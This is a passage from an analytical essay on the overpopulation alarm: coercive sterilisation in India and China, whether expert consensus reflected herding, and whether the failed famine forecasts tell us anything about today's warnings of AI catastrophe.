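The campaign failed even as population control. It reached about 8 per cent of couples of childbearing age, which should have visibly reduced births. Pelras and Renk found that birth rates fell in every state between the early and late 1970s, but fell no further in the states that had sterilised most. Some of the men sterilised were over 55 or had finished having children. The campaign was a major issue in the election of March 1977, which Gandhi lost, and contraceptive use then declined and stagnated for a time. In *India's Population Policy*, a World Bank staff paper, Gulhati called the episode a "brief flirtation" with coercion but recognised that it had badly set back family planning.

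The sterilisation campaign may also have made parents avoid doctors. Pelras and Renk measured coercion in each state by how far sterilisations exceeded the target, as a percentage of the target, and compared brothers and sisters born before and after the campaign. Where this measure was one standard deviation higher, the younger children were 17 per cent less likely to have had any vaccine. States with harsh campaigns may have differed in other ways, but most such differences would have affected the older children as well. When India resumed family planning, it relied mainly on sterilising women, which is riskier than a vasectomy.

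### Foreign pressure on India

According to *Human Carrying Capacity and Human Health*, President Johnson sent India wheat in 1966 on condition that it speed up an already vigorous family planning campaign. India began setting sterilisation targets at about the same time. Johnson was pressuring a government that needed the grain to feed people, which was wrong even if every couple in the programme had been willing. But he did this ten years before the Emergency. Astral Codex Ten goes further, claiming that Johnson demanded mass sterilisation and was one of Ehrlich's supporters. Johnson can't have taken the policy from *The Population Bomb*, which appeared two years after he set his conditions.

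Astral Codex Ten also claims that the World Bank made its help in 1975 conditional on more sterilisations, and that the Ford and Rockefeller foundations provided much of the funding. The evidence that the Bank approved of the campaign is clearer than the evidence that it set this condition. McNamara welcomed the campaign, and as late as 1983 a Bank report blamed the abuses on "undue pressure by overzealous workers". De Silva and Tenreyro found, however, that governments themselves supplied most family planning funds in Asia.

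Foreigners had more influence on the reasoning. Coale and Hoover's argument that fewer births would make India richer greatly impressed Indian policy makers. Under the Emergency, the health ministry gave the argument a harsher form, writing that "over-population aggravates poverty" and that the effort should concentrate on villages and slums. Still, Indian politicians had discussed compulsion for years, and an Indian government tried it on this scale only after suspending elections and civil liberties.

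### China's one-child policy

China introduced its one-child policy in 1979, after most of its fertility decline. Fertility fell from 5.7 births per woman in 1970 to 2.6 in 1980, during a campaign with the slogan "Later, longer, fewer". The state raised the minimum age of marriage to 25 for women in cities, required gaps of three or four years between births, and limited couples to three children, so Potts is too generous in calling the campaign largely voluntary. Given its timing, the one-child policy can account for little of the decline, and the economist Junsen Zhang, whom de Silva and Tenreyro cite, finds that it explains only a small change in fertility.

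The case for Western influence on China's one-child policy centres on Song Jian, a missile scientist. According to the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, he met European mathematicians at a 1978 conference in Helsinki and learned of their work applying control theory to population, some of it inspired by *The Limits to Growth*. Back in China, he and his colleagues projected that the population would pass four billion within a century if women kept having three children each. Greenhalgh argues that these calculations persuaded leaders that nearly everyone had to be limited to one child.

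Other scholars, including the sociologist Wang Feng, think the projections mattered less. Officials were already urging couples to stop at one child before Song's results became known, and the new leadership had staked its authority on raising income per head quickly. The state also had a decade of experience controlling births. Western models probably made the strictest version of the policy look scientific, but they don't explain why China wanted to limit births or how it could force people to comply. The Western influence came from World3, not from Ehrlich's famine forecast.

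### Who is answerable?

The historian Matthew Connelly makes the fullest case against these policies in *Fatal Misconception* (2008). He describes an international network of foundations, experts and officials who thought they knew better than poor people how many children the poor should have, and who were not accountable to the people they affected. He argues that the sterilisation campaign during India's Emergency grew out of that outlook and the targets and payments it had encouraged. He has good evidence that the network tolerated abuse. In 1983, while China was carrying out its largest sterilisation drive, the United Nations gave its first population award jointly to Indira Gandhi and China's family planning minister, Qian Xinzhong.

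Potts, a physician who spent his career promoting contraception, accuses Connelly of rewriting history to make all family planning look coercive. This accusation goes too far. Potts himself quotes a passage in which Connelly records that Reimert Ravenholt's population office at USAID refused to support programmes that created demand for contraception, and that Ravenholt resisted pressure to experiment with incentives. But Potts is right that many people in the movement rejected compulsion at the time. In a 1969 lecture in London, Potts called talk of compulsory sterilisation "dangerous and unnecessary". Iran later reduced its fertility faster than China did, and without a one-child rule.

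Potts also thinks Gandhi turned to force during the Emergency because she believed that, otherwise, only economic development could reduce births, and that population growth was holding development back. Singh's statement fits this explanation well. The explanation also suggests that the most harmful part of the alarm was the claim that voluntary family planning could never work in time. Davis argued for that claim carefully and mainly wanted social reforms. Ehrlich combined it with his certainty that famine was coming, and concluded that population control would require "many apparently brutal and heartless decisions".

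Ehrlich is to blame for publicly recommending coercion, even if the people who carried it out never read him. He backed compulsory sterilisation in India and was astonished that Americans could object to "insisting on population control as the price of food aid". Astral Codex Ten also says that his ideas led to several million forced sterilisations, which is much harder to support. The sterilisation proposal came from an Indian minister, Sripati Chandrasekhar, and nothing shows that Sanjay Gandhi acted on Ehrlich's advice.

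Johnson is more directly responsible because he used food as leverage, though he demanded faster family planning, not the abuses of 1976. McNamara and others at the World Bank share the blame for praising a campaign whose methods they could have discovered. The officials who designed payments and quotas without asking how these would affect the poor are also partly to blame. The demographers who warned that fast population growth would slow development, and the doctors who offered women contraceptives they were free to refuse, are not guilty of coercion just because they shared a concern with people who practised it.

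## Was the consensus a product of herding?

Most experts in the 1960s were concerned about population growth, but few accepted the famine forecast. Herding could explain why the concern was so widespread, or why some people were so sure of famine. The table lists four signs we would expect to see if there was herding, each with another possible explanation.

| Sign | Why herding would produce it | What else could produce it |
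|---|---|---|
| Few independent sources behind many voices | People repeat each other instead of gathering evidence | One source is better than the rest, and everyone sensibly uses it |
| Private doubt with public assent | People follow the crowd against their own evidence | A shared goal matters more to them than the disagreement |
| Penalties for dissent | The group can't defend its belief by argument | The critics are wrong, and their colleagues tell them so |
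| Slow correction after failure | People never held the belief because of the evidence | The belief also has other support, which still stands |

A sign counts for little unless we can rule out the explanation in the last column.

### Few sources, many voices

Many of the people who raised the alarm did rely on the same few sources. Vogt and Osborn took their population analysis from Burch and his Bureau, Ehrlich and the Paddocks both relied on Raymond Ewell for India, and thousands of scientists signed statements that contained no new data. The economic case relied on almost as few sources. Merchant writes that Coale and Hoover's 1958 simulation of India served for the next thirty years as evidence that lower birth rates would make poor countries richer. Merchant and Grace write that demographers used that single study to persuade heads of state across the developing world.

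Statisticians can express how much such overlap matters. Suppose n experts each estimate some quantity, such as the next harvest. Each expert's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has an error with variance

σ² · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n

If m experts made completely independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent opinions the n experts are worth:

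m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.1, a hundred experts count as 100 / 10.9, or about nine, independent experts. With r = 0.5, they count as 100 / 50.5, or about two. Adding more experts hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent experts, m, can never exceed 1/r. More than 2,600 scientists signed the 1968 protest against the Pope's ban on contraception. If r was 0.1, they counted as just under ten independent experts, compared with about nine for a hundred signers.

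But nobody knows what r was. To measure it, we would need the same experts' forecasts on many questions with known answers. Petitions can't replace those forecasts, because a signature isn't an estimate and scientists who disagreed didn't sign. Even a measured r would not show that the experts had herded, because experts who copy each other, read the same accurate census or use the same faulty model can all have a correlation of 0.5. A small m also doesn't make a belief false, since two well-informed people can be right.

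Some of the overlap arose because people independently saw the same evidence. Greenhalgh (1996), in *The Social Construction of Population Science*, recounts that demographers who had studied Western countries regarded growth of more than 1.5 per cent a year as quite high. In the late 1940s and early 1950s they gradually realised that much of the non-industrial world was growing much faster. They could see that these rates were extraordinary without Vogt or Moore telling them. Anyone who read a newspaper also knew about India's bad harvests of 1965–67.

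Relying on the same census does no harm if the census is accurate. But Ehrlich and the Paddocks relied on the same man's opinion about how fast Indian farmers could learn, and the people who used Coale and Hoover's study all relied on its assumptions. In both cases, the number of people who agreed added almost nothing to the evidence.

### What demographers kept to themselves

In the 1960s many leading demographers thought the biologists were wrong about the United States, but they said so mainly to each other. Merchant thinks this was probably because public fear of overpopulation brought demography money and, as the Population Council's leaders found, made Americans friendlier to family planning. Merchant and Grace state the motive more firmly, writing that demographers "rarely made their opposition public" because the alarm won support for their own programme.

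In Banerjee's example of an information cascade, diners with a tip for restaurant B follow others into A. The demographers did not do quite the same thing, because they never adopted Ehrlich's view of the United States. They merely avoided contradicting it where outsiders would hear. But a chemist or a congressman could easily have taken their silence for agreement, so the demographers may have contributed to herding among outsiders.

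Some demographers disagreed publicly. In 1971 Newsweek quoted Conrad Taeuber, who supervised the 1970 census, as saying that "economic and social factors are more important than population growth" as threats to American life. The demographers on President Nixon's population commission took a similar view. In 1970 Frank Notestein declined an editor's request to review a new book by Ehrlich because he had "been saying such nasty things about Ehrlich and doing so publicly" that his friends would never believe he could be fair. Coale's 1968 attack appeared in Population Index, where other scientists could have read it.

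The timing suggests an alliance of convenience. Demographers held back in the 1950s and for most of the 1960s, while both camps wanted voluntary family planning abroad. They became more outspoken when Ehrlich and his allies called for explicit limits on childbearing. Coale thought that forcing people to use contraception was "more likely to bring down the government than the birth rate". Demographers believed in family planning and also received funding to study it, so it is hard to tell whether their beliefs or the funding had kept them quiet.

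Their silence mattered less for the famine forecast than Merchant's account might suggest, because the doubts they held back were mostly about pollution, crime and crowding in the United States. Speaking out earlier would have damaged Ehrlich's case about the United States more than his predictions for India. There is little sign that they privately doubted the concern about population growth itself. *Why has low fertility become a polarized issue?* describes the family planning programmes of the period as having "strong support from the demographic community", and Coale and Notestein devoted much of their careers to the idea behind them.

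### Funders and dissenters

People can also come to agree because the same patrons pay them. In the 1980s two scholars argued that this had happened to demography. One was Paul Demeny, in *Social science and population policy* (1988). The other was Dennis Hodgson, in a series of essays that included *Orthodoxy and Revisionism in American Demography* (1988). Greenhalgh summarises their case, which runs roughly as follows:

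1. Demography had no secure place in American universities, so it depended on governments and foundations for money.
2. During the Cold War, these patrons feared that fast population growth would make poor countries turn communist, and they wanted to lower birth rates.
3. They saw family planning programmes as virtually the only way to do it.
4. Demographers therefore concentrated on how to run such programmes, and neglected what parents wanted and the conditions in which they lived.

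Some demographers had admitted the problem much earlier. In 1959 Philip Hauser and Otis Dudley Duncan, who edited a standard handbook, wrote that building science was "a subordinate and less than autonomous motive" for their profession.

The history of demographic transition theory shows how much demand for a theory could affect its reception. Warren Thompson published a version in 1929, and it made little impression. Notestein and Kingsley Davis published theirs in 1945, when the United States was planning the post-war world, and it quickly became famous. Notestein had presented his version to a conference on world food problems. Greenhalgh, following the historian Simon Szreter, attributes the difference in reception to the new demand for such ideas.

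Notestein and Davis then changed their minds about what to do. Their theory implied that birth rates would fall as countries grew richer, more urban and better educated. By the mid-1950s they wanted governments to lower birth rates directly, although, as Greenhalgh points out, no one had shown that better contraceptives alone would reduce births in farming societies. Hodgson's *Demography as social science* offers a better explanation for the change than funding. When demographers applied the theory to poor countries in the 1940s, it seemed to predict that population growth would outpace economic growth, so the countries might never become rich enough for births to fall. Notestein began to recommend family planning in about 1945, seven years before he and John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council. The Council's money therefore can't explain why he changed his mind, though it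 helps explain why his approach came to dominate the field.

Greenhalgh, who worked at the Council for ten years, thinks these critics are too hard on demographers, because every social science has had to please its patrons. That is a fair defence of the demographers, but the need to please patrons can distort a field's work even if every other field faces it too.

The pressure worked through rewards, and there is little evidence that anyone punished dissenters. Coale was president of the demographers' professional society when he attacked the campaign for fewer American births. Notestein had run the Population Council, which also published Demeny's critique as a working paper. Simon Kuznets won a Nobel prize after questioning the link between population growth and poverty. According to Merchant, the demographer who became most marginal in his profession was Davis, who sided with Ehrlich.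 Any pressure to conform within demography therefore worked against the environmental alarm.

The funders mainly influenced which questions demographers studied. Merchant writes that once Coale and Hoover had supposedly proved that poor countries needed lower birth rates, the funders paid for research on how to lower them. Fewer people then had a reason to check whether the original result was right. This is a milder fault than suppressing criticism, but it can be just as effective at keeping a mistake from being corrected.

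### Honours after the forecast failed

Raymond Pearl had renounced his theories when they failed in the 1930s, but Ehrlich kept his theory and his standing. In 1990, the year he paid Julian Simon for losing their bet, he received the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awards in fields without a Nobel Prize. *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich*, a page from MAHB, an environmental group he founded, also lists the Heinz Award in 1995, shared with Anne Ehrlich, and the Tyler Prize in 1998.

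Ehrlich would have deserved honours for his biology alone. Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) calls him "a giant in his field of evolutionary and population biology", and a prize for studying butterflies is not evidence about famine. But some of the praise was for the alarm itself. MacArthur Foundation's *About Paul's Work* begins by calling him "a pioneer in alerting the public to the problems of overpopulation" before turning to his butterflies. At the least, the honours show that a scientist could be wrong about hundreds of millions of deaths without losing his colleagues' respect.

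The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published its tribute to Ehrlich on 18 November 2026, eight months after he died. Two weeks later, Demsas complained that it gave *The Population Bomb* only one paragraph and put the phrase "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She wrote that someone who read only the tribute would think Ehrlich was a butterfly researcher who also happened to be interested in human beings. The journal had published similar tributes to Stephen Hawking and Daniel Kahneman, and she pointed out that later research had confirmed one of Hawking's predictions and most of Kahneman's classic findings on risk. She thought Ehrlich's failed predictions deserved the same serious attention.

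She has a good case against the journal, but the tribute is weak evidence of herding, because people who write in memory of a colleague usually play down his mistakes, whatever they think of them. Not every scientific journal played down Ehrlich's mistakes, either. In Nature's obituary, published a week after Ehrlich's death, Dorling criticised his "overemphasis on population growth" and its influence on oppressive policies.

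Scientists were slower to reconsider the belief that population growth was the main cause of environmental damage. In 1992, two decades after Barry Commoner's figures on American pollution, the Royal Society in London issued a joint statement that blamed population growth for the environmental crisis. In *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?*, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes recalls that climate scientists, when asked what to do about climate change, used to answer "Address population growth". She thought this made no sense, because the main cause was burning fossil fuels. The answer had some basis, since more people burn more fuel, but the scientists seem to have given it out of habit. This is the best example of slow correction in the episode, though it concerns environmental damage rather than famine.

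Economists changed their minds faster. In *Swimming?*, a talk to the Population Association of America, Pritchett (2008) listed some of the reasons. In the 1980s economic growth slowed sharply in many poor countries, including much of Latin America, even though their population growth had already been slowing. Economic growth also rose and fell too abruptly to be explained by population change, which is gradual. By 1986 the National Research Council had roughly halved the estimated benefit of lower birth rates. That was 28 years after Coale and Hoover's study, but only a few years after the contrary evidence began to accumulate.

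### An error shared by the models

The forecasters could also have made the same mistake without copying each other, by leaving the same things out of their reasoning. Many of them worked out how much food a larger population would need, compared it with expected harvests and called the difference a shortage, without accounting for how people would respond.

Suppose that, at today's price, people want to buy 10 per cent more grain than farmers plan to grow. Counting needs, a forecaster would predict a shortfall of 10 per cent. But the price will rise. If each 1 per cent rise in price leads farmers to grow 0.3 per cent more and buyers to use 0.2 per cent less, the gap closes when

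0.3p + 0.2p = 10

so p = 20. The price goes up by 20 per cent, farmers grow 6 per cent more grain, and people use 4 per cent less. Some of that 4 per cent is grain that farmers would have fed to animals, and some is food that poor families can no longer afford, so the adjustment can be cruel. But the shortage is much smaller than the forecast, and the higher price also gives people a reason to drill wells and breed better seed.

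The famine forecasts, World3 and Coale and Hoover's study each left out or played down some response of this kind, from prices, inventions, family size or the extra workers themselves. Pritchett lists "economic planning models", which calculated how to meet a population's "needs", among the ideas that people took for granted at the time.

If people had mainly copied each other, we would expect agreement among those who worked together, whereas if they had mainly shared a model, we would expect it among those with the same training. The record fits the second pattern better. Demographers and biologists had allied organisations and a common campaign, yet they disagreed about the environment for fifty years. Colin Clark and Julian Simon, economists who looked at how farmers and markets adapt, rejected the Malthusian argument. The test isn't decisive, because a discipline is also a social circle.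 A biology student who learned from his teacher that every population grows towards a fixed limit was both using a model and copying someone.

### How the media chose the boldest voice

The public may also have heard a consensus that didn't exist, because journalists prefer striking forecasts. Suppose a hundred experts estimate how fast food output will grow, each without consulting the others. Their average is 2.5 per cent a year, and the estimates are spread around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. In a group of a hundred, the gloomiest estimate will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average:

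2.5 − (2.5 × 0.5) = 1.25 per cent a year

With population growing by 2 per cent a year, the average expert expects food per person to rise slightly every year. The most pessimistic expert expects it to fall by about 0.75 per cent a year. If television producers always invite the most pessimistic expert, viewers will think that scientists predict hunger, even though nobody has herded and the experts are right on average.

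Ehrlich's career fits this explanation well. According to Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t*, Johnny Carson repeatedly invited Ehrlich onto his show, which drew about 10 million viewers a night. Ehrlich's wit, as well as his gloom, suited television. Kovarik notes that his predictions made headlines for decades. In 2023, when Ehrlich was 90, the CBS programme 60 Minutes featured him again, and its presenter told viewers that he might have lived to see "some of his dire prophecies come true". Coale, by contrast, replied to the alarm in a presidential address to other demographers.

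This explains much of what the public remembers, but not the concern among officials. Draper's committee and the National Academy of Sciences had both taken up population growth years before Ehrlich appeared on television.

### Swimming, smoking or solving?

Pritchett offers three ways to understand people in the past whose actions now look strange or shocking:

- **Swimming:** they shared a belief so common that nobody examined it, as a fish doesn't notice water.
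- **Smoking:** a committed few held a belief that others at the time thought odd and unsupported, so one wonders what they were smoking. His examples are early Christians and abolitionists, so such people are not always wrong.
- **Solving:** they faced a hard situation and did the best they could.

He thinks belief in the population bomb was part of the general outlook in the 1970s, and that after enough false alarms only a few people still held it. That account describes the public mood well, but it treats as one two beliefs that had different histories among experts.

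The famine forecast was closer to the smoking case from the start. Ehrlich and the Paddocks were a committed few, and there was no expert consensus on famine that herding could explain. Copying played a part within this small group, since Ehrlich relied on the Paddocks and both relied on Ewell, but it doesn't explain why they were certain when Ewell was not. More likely, they were certain because their reasoning left out how farmers and governments would respond, and because Ehrlich was willing to state a possibility as a fact. Publicity then made a minority view look like the scientific consensus. Some laymen and some scientists from other fields probably accepted it because eminent people seemed to agree.

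Concern about population growth was mostly a response to the evidence, with some herding. Population in poor countries really was growing faster than anything demographers had seen, and a sensible person who had never heard of Vogt or Moore would have worried about it. After a serious review in 1986, the National Research Council still favoured slower growth. But experts had been too sure of how much harm population growth did. In 1971 the Academy kept its large estimate of the benefits of lower birth rates despite Kuznets's findings. Repeated reliance on a single study and the interests of funders probably made the case look stronger than it was. They also helped to make family planning look like the obvious remedy, ahead of land reform, schools and better farm prices.

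## What do sceptics of AI risk infer from the case, and does it follow?

Some writers who compare AI doom to the overpopulation alarm conclude that the danger from AI is imaginary. Others conclude only that people should distrust the forecasters or the policies they recommend. The failure of the famine forecast supports some of these conclusions much better than others.

### Who makes the comparison

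Pessimists Archive opened its 2023 essay with a line from Ehrlich that a reader might take for Yudkowsky's: "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". Yudkowsky had just written in Time that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI was the death of everyone on Earth, and well-known people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the training of powerful AI. The essay, which Human Progress reprinted, calls Ehrlich and Yudkowsky fatalists and predicts that Yudkowsky will prove just as wrong as Ehrlich.

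The psychologist Steven Pinker made a shorter version of the comparison in 2018, placing overpopulation first among the "dreadful visions" that had frightened people for decades, and robots that will enslave us among the newer ones. Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) offers a general theory of such fears, with Ehrlich and *The Limits to Growth* among its examples. Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, treats Ehrlich and the World3 team as forerunners of people who now use computers to predict the end of the world.

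The bluntest version of the sceptics' argument is an Issues & Insights editorial, *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026). It opens with quotations from Ehrlich, the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic. Ehrlich predicted in 1970 that 100 to 200 million people a year would be starving within ten years. Coxon's quotation is "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade." Further down, however, the editorial quotes his actual post, in which he wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could" do so. Placing the quotations side by side hides the difference between Ehrlich's own prediction and Coxon's report of what other people thought possible.

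### The record of past alarms

The simplest argument is that people have predicted doom before and were wrong. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the danger from AI seriously, responded in 2024 by pointing out that people have also worried too little. Tobacco killed a great many smokers and leaded petrol poisoned children before the public took either seriously enough. One failed alarm shows only that alarms can fail, which everyone already knew. Alexander compared the argument to reasoning that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

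Alexander then noticed that his own side had also picked a single example because it suited the conclusion. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had enjoyed the story as a warning against calling superintelligent AI impossible.

Sceptics have a fairer version of the argument. They need not claim that nothing ever goes wrong, only that people tend to overestimate new threats. That is a claim about a reference class, the whole set of similar past cases, and testing it takes a full list of alarms, true and false. If we start by treating every possible share of true alarms as equally likely, and then count the known cases, the chance that the next alarm is true is

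(true alarms + 1) / (all alarms + 2)

With five true and five false alarms, this gives 6/12, or 50 per cent. If we then pick another alarm at random and it turns out to be false, the estimate falls to 6/13, or about 46 per cent. So even a randomly chosen example lowers the estimate by only about four points for a reader who already knows ten cases.

Writers choose Ehrlich because he failed so badly, so his case is not a random sample of alarms. Anyone who looks through enough alarms will find a bad failure, whether most alarms are true or most are false. Suppose that nine in ten are true. A randomly chosen alarm will be false only 10 per cent of the time, but someone who searches fifty for a false one will succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. Finding a false alarm this way is therefore almost no evidence of what share of alarms are false. The table applies this to a reader who starts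 with five true alarms and five false ones.

| What the reader learns | Chance that the next alarm is true |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 50 per cent |
| A randomly chosen alarm was false | 46.2 per cent |
| Someone looked through ten new alarms and found at least one false | 49.8 per cent |
| One of the five false alarms, told again | 50 per cent |

Most people who hear about Ehrlich in an argument over AI are in one of the last two rows.

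### Two counts with opposite results

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, tried to draw up a proper list of past alarms like the one over global warming. They searched the literature and asked experts for suggestions. In *The Global Warming Alarm*, they report that they received 71 proposals and kept 26. To qualify, an alarm had to rest on forecasts that human activity would cause catastrophe through the physical environment, have the support of experts, politicians and the media, and come with calls for strong action. None of the 26 forecasts was accurate. In The Washington Times (2013), they gave "population growth and famine in the 1960s" as one example.

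By the formula above, no true alarms out of 26 would give the next one a 1/28 chance of being true, or under 4 per cent. That would strongly support the sceptics if the list were a fair sample. But Green and Armstrong had decided that concern about global warming was political and unscientific before they looked for similar cases, and a search for things that resemble a false alarm will mostly turn up false alarms. *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes the general approach as appealing but the execution as "disturbingly flawed".

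A count from the other side reached almost the opposite result. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, meaning that governments had regulated a minor or non-existent risk. They concluded that only four fitted that definition. If we counted the other 84 as true alarms, the next alarm would have a 94 per cent chance of being true. That estimate would be far too high. Critics objected that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many uncertain risks "real" without evidence of harm, for instance by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a fact.

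Collections of ignored warnings are no more representative. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner note that most of the cases in the agency's reports on early warnings are ones where nobody acted in time. The agency was looking for such failures in order to learn from them. Nobody seems to have compiled a list of alarms without already knowing how they ended, and until someone does, the estimate can be almost anything between 4 and 94 per cent.

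Even a fair list would need rules for scoring. Landau-Taylor counts the fears of the 1920s and 1930s as a failed apocalypse. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mostly through air attack. Air forces did burn whole cities, and the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, but civilisation survived. Alexander lists the same war as a case where a prophecy of mass death came true. Both descriptions are accurate, so the score depends on whether one is counting forecasts of collapse or of catastrophe. Disasters that people prevented are also hard to score. Programmers repaired a great deal of software before 2000, and many people now remember the fear of a computer failure that January as a false alarm.

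Tyler Austin Harper, in his New York Times essay *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, finds comfort in the fact that nearly every generation has thought it would be the last and "yet the human species has persisted". But only a species that has survived can look back on its record, so a perfect record of survival is weaker evidence than it looks. It is still some evidence, because if extinction had always been close, there would probably have been more near misses. Harper also recognises that the record of past alarms is mixed. He thinks that experts stirred up the population scare, but that the nuclear fears of the Cold War responded to a real threat.

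### Explaining the belief instead of answering it

A second group consists of debunking arguments, which challenge the belief in doom by explaining why people hold it. Pessimists Archive says evolution has led humans to see impending doom "even when it’s not there". Landau-Taylor offers a historical explanation. He finds no popular fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation. In the 1860s British intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public hardly noticed. In his account, the two world wars then persuaded people that humanity was bound to destroy itself, and since then they have wanted stories about how it will happen.

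These two explanations don't fit together well. If evolution alone produced the fear, the Victorians should have felt it too. Landau-Taylor's version is the better one because it says when the fear should appear and how it should develop:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their logic is usually sound.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of its happening within a decade or two, using looser arguments.
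3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the picture and drop the qualifications.
4. After 20 or 30 years without an apocalypse, most people lose interest, though nobody has refuted the original argument.

The population case fits this only in part. The vivid popular books came before the careful work. Vogt and Osborn published their bestsellers ten years before Coale and Hoover's simulation, and Ehrlich published his four years before World3. Public concern also did not fade as expected, since most Americans in Pew's 2014 survey still thought food and resources would run short.

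Even if the theory is right and people have a strong appetite for doom, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. Someone might, before hearing any experts, give a danger a 10 per cent chance of being real. If real dangers cause a public alarm nine times in ten and imaginary ones three times in ten, hearing the alarm should raise his estimate to 25 per cent. If the appetite for doom is so strong that imaginary dangers also cause an alarm nine times in ten, his estimate should stay at 10 per cent. He has lost a reason to believe in the danger without gaining a reason to disbelieve in it. To give him one, the sceptic would have to show that imaginary dangers cause alarm more often than real ones do. This is possible, since some real dangers, such as lead in petrol, make dull stories, but none of these writers shows it.

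Alexander points out that people also have motives to ignore a threat that would be frightening to think about or expensive to fix. Anyone who dismisses one side's belief by explaining its psychology has to do the same for the other side, and then has only the arguments left to judge. Social explanations also account for less of the population alarm than sceptics suppose, because concern about population growth was mostly a response to evidence, with some herding.

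### From "possible" to "soon"

Landau-Taylor's most useful criticism is about reasoning rather than psychology. He argues that in every case people leap without justification from the claim that an apocalypse is possible in principle to the claim that it is coming soon. Ehrlich made exactly this leap. He could prove that population growth must stop eventually, but he could not infer from that what harvests would be like in the 1970s.

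Landau-Taylor and Recht both think numbers help to hide the leap. Recht calls the result "illusory objectivity". Ehrlich had only rough sums, and World3 then gave similar ideas the authority of charts and simulations. Recht borrows from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, who calls such methods "technologies of hubris" because they turn choices about values into technical matters that only experts may discuss. Landau-Taylor's AI example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might transform the world. Cotra admitted to assuming a "relatively unrealistic path" to such AI because it was simpler to analyse.

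The criticism is fair, but a forecast based on unrealistic assumptions might give a date that is too late as easily as one that is too early. Landau-Taylor writes that the technology of 2026 "does not seem especially close" to destroying civilisation. He offers no evidence for this claim, although the dispute depends on it.

He does accept that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge on its technical merits. His history can therefore help a reader decide which step of that reasoning to check, but not whether the step is sound. The part of the Pessimists Archive essay that is about AI also has to be judged on its technical merits. Yudkowsky had compared people fighting a superhuman AI to a child playing chess against a strong computer, and the essay objects that chess, unlike the real world, has fixed limits and is easy to simulate. The strength of that objection does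 not depend on whether Ehrlich was right.

Recht's last argument counts against the comparison. He thinks that scenarios such as *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, are "design documents, not forecasts", because they compile what engineers and executives say they want to build. The companies are spending trillions of dollars to build it. If he is right, the scenarios deserve more attention than Ehrlich's did, since nobody in 1968 was spending money to bring about the famines he predicted. Recht mocks the forecasters, but he writes that the companies' desires "are what should scare us".

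### People adapt and invent

The third argument is that forecasters of doom leave out human ingenuity. Pessimists Archive writes that agricultural efficiency tripled while the population doubled, and that people can innovate their way out of scarcity. Issues & Insights adds an example from oil. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter warned that the world could use up all its proven reserves by the end of the next decade, but America's proven reserves alone are now 28 per cent larger than they were then. Proven reserves are only what companies have already found and can extract at a profit, so they grow when a higher price makes it worth looking for more.

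The lesson that the population case supports best is that anyone who predicts a disaster by extending a trend should have to explain why nobody will respond to it. The famine forecasters assumed that farmers and governments would go on much as before, and that was their worst mistake.

But the argument proves less than sceptics want, because alarm is one of the ways people adapt. Landau-Taylor offers pollution as a fear that industry dealt with in the normal course of business, through air scrubbers, better landfills and cleaner incinerators, but he also mentions that most wealthy countries made such improvements compulsory in the 1970s. Factories fitted expensive filters because worried voters led governments to pass laws and engineers found ways to comply, not because the price of dirty air had gone up. Telling those voters to relax because people always adapt would have weakened the pressure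 for those laws.

Adaptation also takes time and a chance to learn from mistakes. After two failed monsoons, India imported wheat and then grew more of its own. Yudkowsky argues, in Landau-Taylor's summary, that humanity would have to solve the problem of AI's goals completely on the first try. The history of population can't show whether he is right. If he is, past success with food and smog is a poor guide to AI. The sceptics' optimism is much better supported if AI systems fail in small ways before they can fail in large ones.

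### Forecasters who never concede

Sceptics base their fourth argument on how Ehrlich behaved after his forecast failed. He moved his dates, and when asked in 2015 whether he still agreed with everything in his book, he said his language "would be even more apocalyptic today", according to Astral Codex Ten. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) calls him "never right but never in doubt". Pessimists Archive expects Yudkowsky to behave the same way. It quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asking "How many years do you have to not have the world end" before you admit that your reason was wrong. It also asks Yudkowsky to name the latest date at which he would concede, and predicts that he will never concede.

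Every forecaster ought to have an answer to Brand's question. Ehrlich deserves credit for making it easy to ask, because people can check a forecast that gives a number and a date. Demsas praises him for being "remarkably specific" and admits some admiration for his refusal to hedge.

By that standard, people worried about AI vary. Yudkowsky once said that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. American children start kindergarten at about five, so the outcome will be known in 2027 or 2028, but "a fair chance" is consistent with either result. According to Landau-Taylor, he now deliberately gives no dates. His main claim is about what would happen if someone built a superhuman AI, so years without one can't count against it, though they would count against anyone who said it was about to arrive.

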